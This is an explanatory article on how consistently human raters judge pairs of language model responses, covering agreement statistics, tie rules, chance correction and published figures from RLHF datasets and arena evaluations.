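# How reliably people judge language model responses: agreement between raters, reversals by the same rater, and what one comparison can select

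## How people compare model responses and how agreement is calculated

A language model is a program that writes text in answer to a request, called a prompt. In a comparison, a person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Raters may be paid workers, experts, researchers or visitors to a public website. Developers rely on comparisons because many requests to chatbots, such as writing a poem, have no correct answer that a program can check for. Most people also find it easier to choose between two poems than to write one.

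Raters often disagree with each other, and the same rater sometimes makes a different choice when judging the same responses again. Both problems limit how much a developer can learn from one comparison. Researchers have measured them many times, but the published rates vary widely, partly because studies give raters different options and count ties differently.

### What the rater sees and chooses

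*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early set-up used at Anthropic. A worker types a message, reads two candidate replies, picks the more helpful and honest one, and marks how strong the preference is. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, with about four such choices in a typical conversation. Anthropic's researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as simple choices of equal weight, so their data contain no ties.

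Other projects give raters different options. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option for pairs in which neither response is valid. The researchers left out a tie so that raters would look harder at small differences instead of staying neutral. The voting website Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", as described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). An NVIDIA tool for comparing models that answer questions about driving clips offers strong and mild preferences in each direction, a tie, "both bad" and a skip.

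Raters' choices depend on their instructions as well as on the buttons they are given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave raters a tie button but asked them to use it "sparsely", and let each rater skip up to five questions. With the same three buttons but no such request, the same people would probably have chosen more ties.

### What the choice is for

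The largest use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, to predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

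P(a rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. According to Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, most developers record how strongly raters prefer a response but reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A choice the rater nearly made the other way then counts as much as an obvious one.

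An arena uses the same formula with one score per model instead of one per response. On the current site, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes, and only then learns which models they were, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes cast after the names are shown do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors are unpaid, and the site, then called LMArena, told them there was no pressure to vote when unsure. Model developers can also use Arena votes in training, since the company shares some of them with developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

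A comparison can also decide which output someone uses. A person might ask for two drafts of a letter and send the one they prefer, or a worker in Anthropic's set-up might pick the reply that continues the chat. Reward models and rankings pool thousands of comparisons, so some of the errors cancel, but here the choice depends on a single comparison.

### Most pairs get one label

Comparisons take time and money. Zheng and colleagues, for example, paid $20 for judging 20 questions. A developer with a fixed budget can buy one label for each of many pairs or several labels for each of a few, and developers who want to train a reward model on varied prompts tend to buy one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels on each of 10,461 pairs but kept only one per pair, drawn at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". One of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated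 Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single label on most pairs and several independent labels on only a small subset.

Researchers can measure agreement only on pairs that more than one rater labeled, and these subsets are often small. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, collected 2,990 decisive human preferences, but only 154 of its pairs had more than one annotator. An agreement check in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) used 209 pairs. An agreement rate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points with 154 pairs and 6 with 209. These margins don't account for the possibility that the shared pairs differ from the rest. Some datasets have more overlap, such as HelpSteer2, for which Wang and colleagues' vendor sent every pair to between three and five raters.

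### Agreement, self-agreement and accuracy

When raters must choose between two responses, A and B, with no tie option, a rater drawn at random from the pool has some probability *p* of choosing A. If *p* is 0.95, nearly everyone prefers A, and if it is 0.5, the pool has no preference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defines the same quantity for two models over a range of prompts and calls its distance from one half the preference margin. Researchers cannot observe *p* directly, but with many labels on one pair they can estimate it from the share that went to A. They cannot tell from a single label whether *p* is 0.95 or 0.55.

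Three quantities that people often lump together as "reliability" come apart once *p* is in view:

- The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two different raters choose the same response.
- The self-agreement rate is the share on which one rater, asked again later, repeats the earlier choice. When the rater picks the other response instead, that is a reversal.
- The accuracy of a judgment is the probability that one comparison picks the response that most of the pool would pick. For a single pair it is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

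If *p* = 0.7 for a pair, two raters both choose A with probability 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time, while one judgment matches the majority 70% of the time. However, *p* does not determine how often raters agree with their own earlier choices. If 70% of the pool firmly prefer A and the other 30% firmly prefer B, every rater repeats the earlier choice. If every rater instead has a 70% chance of choosing A each time, self-agreement is also 58%. Agreement between raters is the same in both pools, so it cannot show whether people have different tastes or answer inconsistently. Only asking the same person again can show that, and researchers seldom do so. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites earlier work that found only 56 papers reporting such a test among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing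 research.

Accuracy here means agreement with the pool's majority, and the majority can be wrong about a fact. Raters may also agree because they misread the instructions in the same way. James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that high agreement shows that raters are consistent, but not that they are measuring what the researcher intended. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preference tasks. Two people who want different things from a response can both judge it well and still disagree.

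### The agreement rate and the tie rule

With a tie option on the menu, the agreement rate has two common definitions:

Ties kept = pairs on which both raters gave the same answer, shared ties included / all pairs

Ties dropped = pairs on which both chose the same response / pairs on which neither rater called a tie

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Both choose A on 35 pairs, both choose B on 25, and both call a tie on 5. On 20 pairs, one rater calls a tie and the other picks a side. On the remaining 15, they choose opposite responses, with one rater choosing A on 8 and the other choosing A on 7.

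| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 35 | 5 | 8 | 48 |
| Rater 1: tie | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rater 1: B | 7 | 5 | 25 | 37 |
| Total | 47 | 15 | 38 | 100 |

The same opinions give different agreement rates depending on how ties are handled. With ties kept, the raters agree on 35 + 25 + 5 = 65 of 100 pairs, or 65%. Dropping every pair that either rater called a tie leaves 75 pairs, and the raters agree on 60 of them, or 80%. Giving half credit when only one rater calls a tie yields 75%. If the researcher had removed the tie button and each rater had flipped a coin wherever they would have used it, the expected rate would be 72.5%.

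Dropping ties also changes which pairs the agreement rate describes. Lee finds that ties are concentrated among pairs with a small preference margin, so dropping them tends to remove the hardest pairs. Lee still drops them to get a best case for how much direction each judgment carries. An agreement rate calculated without ties is also a best case.

Real data show the same pattern as the invented table. In Zheng and colleagues' study, human raters comparing answers to the MT-Bench question set agreed on 63% of votes when ties were counted and 81% when they were left out. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five annotators judge the same 120 answer pairs, after excluding a sixth who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one of the answers.

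Agreement between a person and a program also depends on how ties are counted. ReFigBench's automated judge matched decisive human choices 72.4% of the time, but only 51 to 53% when ties counted as a third answer, depending on the largest score difference the researchers treated as a tie. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a model judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on roughly 100 samples per language. When neither called a tie, the judge and the speaker picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. The paper concludes that they disagree only about whether a pair is a tie. This slightly overstates the result, because they picked opposite winners in the other 7 to 12% of decisive pairs.

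### Agreement by chance

Two raters who choose at random, with every option equally likely, match 50% of the time with two options, 33% with three, and 25% with the arena's four (A, B, tie and "both are bad"). On a six-grade scale, they choose the same grade 17% of the time but favour the same response half the time.

These rates assume that raters use every button equally often, which real raters do not. If two raters each call a tie on a share *t* of pairs and divide the rest evenly between A and B, they match by chance with probability (1 − *t*)²/2 + *t*². That is 45% when *t* is 5%, 38% when *t* is 15%, and lowest, at 33%, when a third of all answers are ties. Asking raters to use the tie button sparingly therefore raises chance agreement towards 50%.

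Agreement percentages from different studies are not directly comparable when their chance levels differ. An agreement rate of 65% with a chance level of 33% covers 48% of the range between chance and perfect agreement. A rate of 70% with a chance level of 50% is higher but covers only 40% of that range.

### Coefficients that correct for chance

Cohen's kappa is that same calculation with a chance level taken from the raters' own habits. If *O* is the observed agreement rate and *E* the rate expected by chance, then

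κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa is 1 at perfect agreement, 0 at chance and negative below it. To find *E*, multiply the two raters' shares for each answer and add up the products. In the invented table that is 0.48 × 0.47 for A, 0.37 × 0.38 for B and 0.15 × 0.15 for ties, which sum to 0.389. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389), or about 0.43. The correction does not undo the effect of the tie rule:

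| | Ties kept | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs counted | 100 | 75 |
| Agreement rate | 65% | 80% |
| Expected by chance | 38.9% | 50.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.59 |

When there are two options and raters use them equally, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so readers can calculate either figure if a paper reports only the other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports both for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labeled by three experts. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which converts to a kappa of 0.43. The paper reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.412 and a Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, of 0.428. By a widely used convention, values in this range count as "moderate", but James notes that not all researchers accept the thresholds behind such labels.

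Kappa is misleading when nearly all answers fall into one category. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should draw on a user's stored preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but their kappa was −0.010. Both had given almost every item the same label, so they would be expected to agree on 97.77% by chance. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the researcher randomizes which response appears first, because raters then choose the first and second responses about equally often.

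Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, and in the quadratic version the weight is the square of the distance between the two answers. Suppose a tie in the invented table is one step from A and one step from B. Each of the 20 pairs with a single tie then has a weight of 1, and each of the 15 pairs with opposite choices has a weight of 4, for a total of 80. The total expected by chance is 168, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 80/168, or 0.52.

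*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses quadratic weights for its six-grade scale so that two raters who call opposite responses "much better" count as disagreeing far more than two who call opposite responses "slightly better". The grades run from −3 to 3 without a zero, so two raters who slightly prefer opposite responses (−1 and 1) are as far apart as two who both prefer the second response, one slightly and one strongly (1 and 3). A high weighted kappa therefore shows that raters' grades are close together, not how often they pick the same winner. Kappa is higher still if the researchers filter out stray labels first.

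Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The chance level comes from all raters' pooled answers. Alpha works for any number of raters, even when some raters skipped some pairs, so it suits projects in which different people label overlapping batches. For the invented table, alpha is 0.43, the same as plain kappa to two decimals.

Alpha also depends on how the researcher codes the answers. The five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* had an alpha of 0.47 when each verdict was recorded as the name of the winning model or a tie. Six models were compared, so there were seven possible labels, but only three could apply to any one comparison. Spreading answers over more labels lowers the agreement expected by chance, so recording the same verdicts as "first", "second" or "tie" would usually give a lower alpha.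 Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.68 on comparisons where both chose a winner.

Some studies ask raters to score each response, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instead of choosing between responses. These studies usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. It can be calculated for one rater's scores or for the average of several raters' scores, and it is always higher for the average when raters agree at all. For example, if it is 0.40 for a single rater, it is 0.77 for the average of five such raters.

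## Agreement between raters in datasets used to train models

In a typical training dataset, two people who compare the same pair of responses prefer the same one 63% to 80% of the time. Published coefficients that correct for chance agreement vary far more, from 0.27 to 0.89, mainly because some research teams discard disagreements before calculating the coefficient.

### OpenAI's hired labelers, 2019 and 2020

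Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used RLHF to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its tasks included continuing a book passage in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. For each comparison, labelers from Scale AI picked the best of four outputs and could not declare a tie. The researchers gave the labelers written instructions and about 100 comparisons marked with the researchers' own choices.

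The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labelers on only 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the summary choices. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.47 among the researchers, but only 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries between researchers and labelers. Part of the gap may have been systematic. Some labelers checked whether a summary copied sentences from the original, as a quick test of accuracy, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences. The labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people.

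Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to close this gap. They focused on Reddit posts, showed two summaries at a time and managed the labelers much more closely. New labelers went through paid training that showed them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed the lowest performers as the project went on.

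Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they took each one to mean without seeing the original post. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. To calculate agreement, the researchers ignored the degree of confidence and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so these are rates with ties dropped:

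| Who agreed with whom | Pairs | Agreement rate (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | Summaries from one small model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries from one small model | 73% ± 4 |
| Labelers with researchers | Training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Labelers with each other | Training data | 72% |
| Labelers with researchers | Final evaluations | 73% ± 3 |
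| Labelers with each other | Final evaluations | 73% ± 2 |

The labelers and the researchers seem to have been about equally consistent. Agreement between labelers and researchers was 4 points higher than agreement among researchers, but that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points.

Correcting for chance allows a rough comparison with the year before, although different models wrote the summaries and labelers now chose between two options instead of four. The researchers' 73% agreement with each other on two-way choices becomes 0.46 after correction, almost the same as the 0.47 in 2019. Between researchers and labelers, the corrected figure for Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to between 0.46 and 0.54. Apparently the researchers found the task about as hard as before, while the labelers came to agree with them about as much as they agreed with each other.

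### Chatbot data from 2022

About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, included brainstorming, dialogue and question answering, and some touched on controversial subjects. Despite this variety, the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5), about as often as the labelers who had only compared summaries of Reddit posts.

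OpenAI had chosen these contractors with a screening test. It also hired a second group from the same vendors, who did not take the test and whose judgments were not used for training. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (± 1.3), more often than the screened contractors did, although the two groups may have judged different pairs.

Anthropic gave less direction to the crowdworkers who built its dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, letting them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It chose which crowdworkers to keep working with by how well they wrote, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with others. On about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.26.

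These comparisons may have been harder than average, since Anthropic's reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The crowdworkers' standards also differed from the researchers' in at least one respect. They often preferred responses with broken web links, which suggests that many of them did not check facts.

### Datasets with several labels per pair

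*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each response, and two more did so if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. After scoring both responses to a prompt, raters also recorded which they preferred on the six-point scale, which has no option for a tie.

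The published dataset leaves out many of the disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored them and calculated agreement on all the annotations. They inferred each rater's preference from the two helpfulness scores, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The quadratic weighted kappa was 0.389.

They did the same for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. The raters could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. Weighted kappa was lower, at 0.268.

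Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where every rating was a tie or a slight preference. The counted pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. The researchers attribute most disagreements to differences in taste and to unclear prompts, not to mistakes.

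HelpSteer2 has three weighted kappas for unfiltered data because its raters did more than one task. Kappa was 0.465 for the first helpfulness scores that raters gave to single responses, 0.389 for preferences inferred from the scores, and 0.489 for direct choices on the six-grade scale. Inferred preferences may have the lowest kappa because each one combines the errors in two scores. Equal scores are also treated as a tie, even when the rater prefers one response. Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the filtered pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

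### What filtering does to the coefficient

Measured agreement between raters on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores rose during the project, from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706, as Wang and colleagues made several changes at once. They clarified the guidelines, including how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. They also collected up to five sets of scores per response but kept only the three that agreed most. The vendor had people review each annotation at least twice and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others.

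The rise in kappa to 0.706 reflects both clearer guidelines, which can make people agree more, and the removal of outlying scores, which raises kappa even if nobody judges any better. The researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. Over the whole project, they and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

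Agreement on coherence, another of the five qualities, started at a kappa of 0.169 and reached only 0.428 after all these steps. Nearly every response in the dataset was coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when most ratings are alike.

Wang and colleagues filtered the direct choices in a similar way, and the coefficient rose even further. The raw weighted kappa was 0.489. For each pair, they kept the three grades closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. This step removed about 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

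After this last step, all three raters favour the same response in every remaining pair that has three labels. Because the scale has no zero, three grades that span at most two points can favour different responses only if each grade is −1 or 1. A mix of the two averages to −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, and the researchers dropped every such pair. The final 0.878 therefore measures how closely raters agree on the strength of a preference, and doesn't show how often they disagree on which response is better.

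The share of dropped pairs is more informative. If 78% of pairs were unanimous and 22% split two to one, two randomly chosen raters of the same pair favoured the same response about 85% of the time. This figure is approximate because a few pairs had fewer than three labels, and it covers only the raters who remained after the researchers removed outliers.

A filter this strong would produce a high coefficient even if the raters were guessing. If three raters each pick one of the six grades at random, there are 216 equally likely combinations. In 60 of them, the grades span at most two points, and in 54 of those 60, all three raters favour the same response. Weighted kappa calculated on the 60 alone is about 0.8.

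Real raters differ from random ones mainly in how many pairs pass the filter. With three random raters, 28% of pairs would pass, while about 90% passed in the real data. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the real raters agreed, because some pairs had five labels and those pairs always pass. At least three of the five labels must favour the same response, and grades on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. The raw 0.489 is the best guide to how far the raters agreed.

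Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, the larger successor from 2025. The more than 6,400 raters who labeled its 40,476 pairs came from 77 countries and regions and included specialists with science degrees or programming experience. The researchers first removed every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid response. They then applied the same filter as before, keeping the three closest grades for each pair and dropping the pair if those grades spanned more than two points.

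The researchers compare the 0.890 with 0.878 for the earlier dataset. However, the 0.890 includes pairs whose grades average to zero, so the comparable figure for the earlier dataset is 0.843. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering for the high coefficient, but a value calculated after filtering cannot show how much each contributed.

Weighted kappa in HelpSteer3-Preference ranges from 0.857 for multilingual prompts to 0.897 for programming. The filter limits how far apart the grades on one pair can be, so kappa depends partly on how widely grades vary from pair to pair. The multilingual raters, who worked for a different vendor, gave mild grades more often, which alone would lower kappa.

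### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset labeled by GPT-4. To check the labels, they had three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, judge 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Two students gave the same answer on 77%, 79% or 80% of pairs, depending on which two were compared. GPT-4 matched the three students on 79%, 84% and 89% of pairs. Each student agreed with GPT-4 more often than with either of the other students, though in some cases only slightly.

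In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how AI agents handle private information. Raters recruited through Prolific read a short scenario and two actions, such as messages, that an agent might take on a user's behalf. They marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, and said which they preferred. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations by 599 people on 1,350 pairs.

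Raters agreed on the preferred response 78.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.606. They agreed about as often (78.4%) on whether a response leaked sensitive information. People also differ on what counts as sensitive in a given situation, though leakage may look like a more factual question than preference.

Several steps in the procedure helped raise these rates. Raters first committed to an answer, then saw an AI-written summary of the information in each response and could revise their choice. The researchers used a language model to check all written explanations, reviewed the raters whose explanations it flagged most often, and removed those who had done poor work, along with all their annotations. They also dropped rushed answers and answers marked "unsure".

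The table gathers the main figures. "Weighted kappa" means the quadratic version throughout.

| Dataset | Raters and task | Ties and exclusions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuning, Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other, best of four | No tie option | About 60% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuning, Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with hired labelers, best of four | No tie option | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
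| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers with each other, two summaries | Indifferent answers dropped | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Contractors with each other, ranking four to nine responses | None reported | 72.6% (screened), 77.3% (unscreened) |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Researchers with crowdworkers, two replies | Crowdworkers' weakest preferences dropped | About 63% |
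| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | Four raters per pair | Ties kept, all annotations | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues | Three to five raters, preferences inferred from scores | Ties kept, all annotations | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters, helpfulness scores | Before changes; after changes; after dropping samples | Weighted kappa 0.465; 0.706; 0.791 |
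| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters, six grades | No tie option; raw; outliers dropped; near-zero averages dropped | Weighted kappa 0.489; 0.843; 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters, six grades | No tie option; outliers and wide disagreements dropped | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| TaP, Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students, two responses | Tie option | 77% to 80% |
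| PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues | Prolific raters, two agent actions | "Unsure" answers and poor raters dropped | 78.1%, kappa 0.606 |

### What raises and lowers agreement

Agreement can depend as much on how different the two responses are as on who compares them. In the Reddit project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which one model trained with RLHF wrote both summaries at a setting that makes its word choices more random. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, in which one summary came from a model without RLHF and the other from the person who wrote the post. Labelers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest pairs, and about 85% when the most proficient judged the easiest.

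Developers often need judgments on pairs of responses that are hard to compare, because RLHF rewards a model for the better of its own similar outputs. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues trained on outputs from a single model. They point out that people often disagree on such pairs even when they understand the task the same way and try to be consistent.

The newer datasets contain pairs that are easier to judge. For TaP, 65 models of very different sizes answered each prompt. Jin and colleagues grouped similar answers into five clusters and kept one answer from each, so the two answers in a pair are seldom very similar.

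For PrivacyAlign, three language models compared the responses in each candidate pair before any person saw them. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if a majority of the models agreed on which response was better and all three agreed that at least one response leaked sensitive information. The rates near 78% in these two datasets are therefore not good evidence that raters have become more reliable since 2020.

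Rater training probably helps, but its effect is hard to separate from that of rater selection. In the Reddit project, OpenAI's labelers learned from the researchers' choices, and they agreed with those researchers more often than Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers. But OpenAI also used this agreement to decide which labelers to keep. The tasks differed too, since a short summary of a known post leaves less room for differences in taste than an open conversation.

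Trained labelers can also change their standards over time. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues put comparisons between model-written and original summaries into most batches and tracked how often labelers preferred each kind. These rates stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group's standards did not change much, although individual labelers could still have changed in opposite directions.

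Discussion had the largest effect on agreement in the Reddit data. After researchers had talked a comparison over, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the original disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could correct, such as a missed detail in the post. But people also give way to each other in conversation, so the 95% doesn't show that each researcher would have reached the same answer alone.

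Asking more people separately can give a more stable answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on training pairs with enough labels, replacing one labeler's choice with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

They also tried removing weak labels after collecting them. For each labeler, they estimated a confidence level above which that person's choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. Choices below this level were less useful for training a reward model, but including them still gave better results than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with others did not help either.

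The HelpSteer researchers removed far more, but with up to five labels per pair, they could discard the outliers and still have three. When a pair has only one label, discarding it means losing the pair.

Filtering by agreement also removes people who judge carefully but have unusual preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided this when they built Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Raters chose one of four responses and were told to rely on their own opinion and disregard what the company or anyone else might value.

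To find careless raters, the researchers included test prompts with only one relevant response. A request for a school science essay, for example, might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. During training, they removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. They also checked samples of the reasons raters gave for their choices. In all, they removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing such checks.

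In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so it is possible to estimate how opinion divides on a single set of responses. With ten judgments, the share of people who chose a given response has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The researchers also prompted a model to write responses that reflect different values, so raters probably agree less often here than in datasets where everyone follows the same guidelines.

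## Agreement between raters in evaluation arenas and benchmarks

When researchers ask someone else to rejudge an arena vote, the second person picks the same response about 73% to 86% of the time. In other evaluations where several people judge the same pairs, published agreement rates range from 44% to 92%, partly because raters call ties far more often in some studies than in others.

### Why arena votes are hard to check

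An arena normally collects one vote per battle, the sites' term for a comparison between two models. Visitors write their own prompts and the site chooses the models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes for Chatbot Arena. Few battles share a prompt, and two visitors who typed the same one would usually get responses from different models, so the votes alone cannot show how often two visitors would agree. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 arena votes in 2023 but could compare them only with the verdicts of language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64% of the time when ties were counted and 87% when they were excluded.

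To measure agreement, researchers have to show the battle afterwards to a second rater, who did not write the prompt and has to guess what the visitor wanted. A visitor who asks for a dinner recipe, for example, may vote based on what is in the fridge and how much time there is to cook, without mentioning either in the prompt. If the second rater disagrees, the visitor may have voted carelessly or had a good reason that the prompt does not include.

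Some sites filter out careless votes without asking a second person to judge the same answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena held online and at a research conference in San Francisco. The organizers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they discarded all votes from any web browser whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the checks, and 22% of those were ties or "both are bad". In a second arena, voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. Such checks catch people who did not read the answers, but they don't measure whether two careful readers would choose the same one.

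### The Chatbot Arena check

Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the battles to Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, without revealing which model had written which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

The last column of the table gives the expected agreement rate if two raters shared only a general preference for GPT-4-Turbo and their choices were otherwise unrelated. It is calculated from the share of battles in which each party preferred GPT-4-Turbo.

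| GPT-4-Turbo against | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Expected from general preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters with expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters with expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Experts with each other | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters with expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters with expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Experts with each other | 79.4% | 76% |

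These rates are uncertain, partly because the paper is unclear about whether there were 160 battles per pairing or 160 in total. With 160 per pairing, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the lowest rate in the table and 5 for the highest. If the total was 160, with 80 per pairing, the margins are about 10 and 7, and sampling error alone could explain why agreement between voters and experts ranges from 72.8% to 83.1%.

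Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreements between the experts to prompts without a single right answer. They say the experts agreed with each other more often than with voters mainly because voters made mistakes or missed factual errors. This explanation fits the battles with Llama-2-13B, where the experts agreed with each other at least 12 percentage points more often than either agreed with the voters. It fits the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo less well, since expert 2 agreed with the voters slightly more often than with expert 1.

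The check also provides less evidence about individual votes than the agreement rates suggest. Expert 1 preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89.4% of its battles with Llama-2-13B, so a program that always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have matched expert 1 about 89% of the time. The voters matched expert 1 72.8% of the time. Across the four comparisons between voters and experts, agreement was on average only about 5 percentage points higher than a shared general preference for one model would produce. These calculations are approximate because the paper does not give its rule for ties. They suggest that voters and experts mostly agreed on which model was better overall, which is the agreement required for a ranking, but agreed much less on which battles the weaker model had won.

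### Later checks of arena votes

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming arena in which visitors can run the code that each model writes. A visitor who asks for a game, for example, can play both versions before voting. To check the votes, the researchers gave 470 randomly chosen sessions to two programmers with more than five years of experience. The programmers ran all the code, tried out the results and had up to ten minutes for each vote.

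The programmers agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). Some of the original voters were also experts, because the site had recruited 15 experienced volunteers and given them guidelines.

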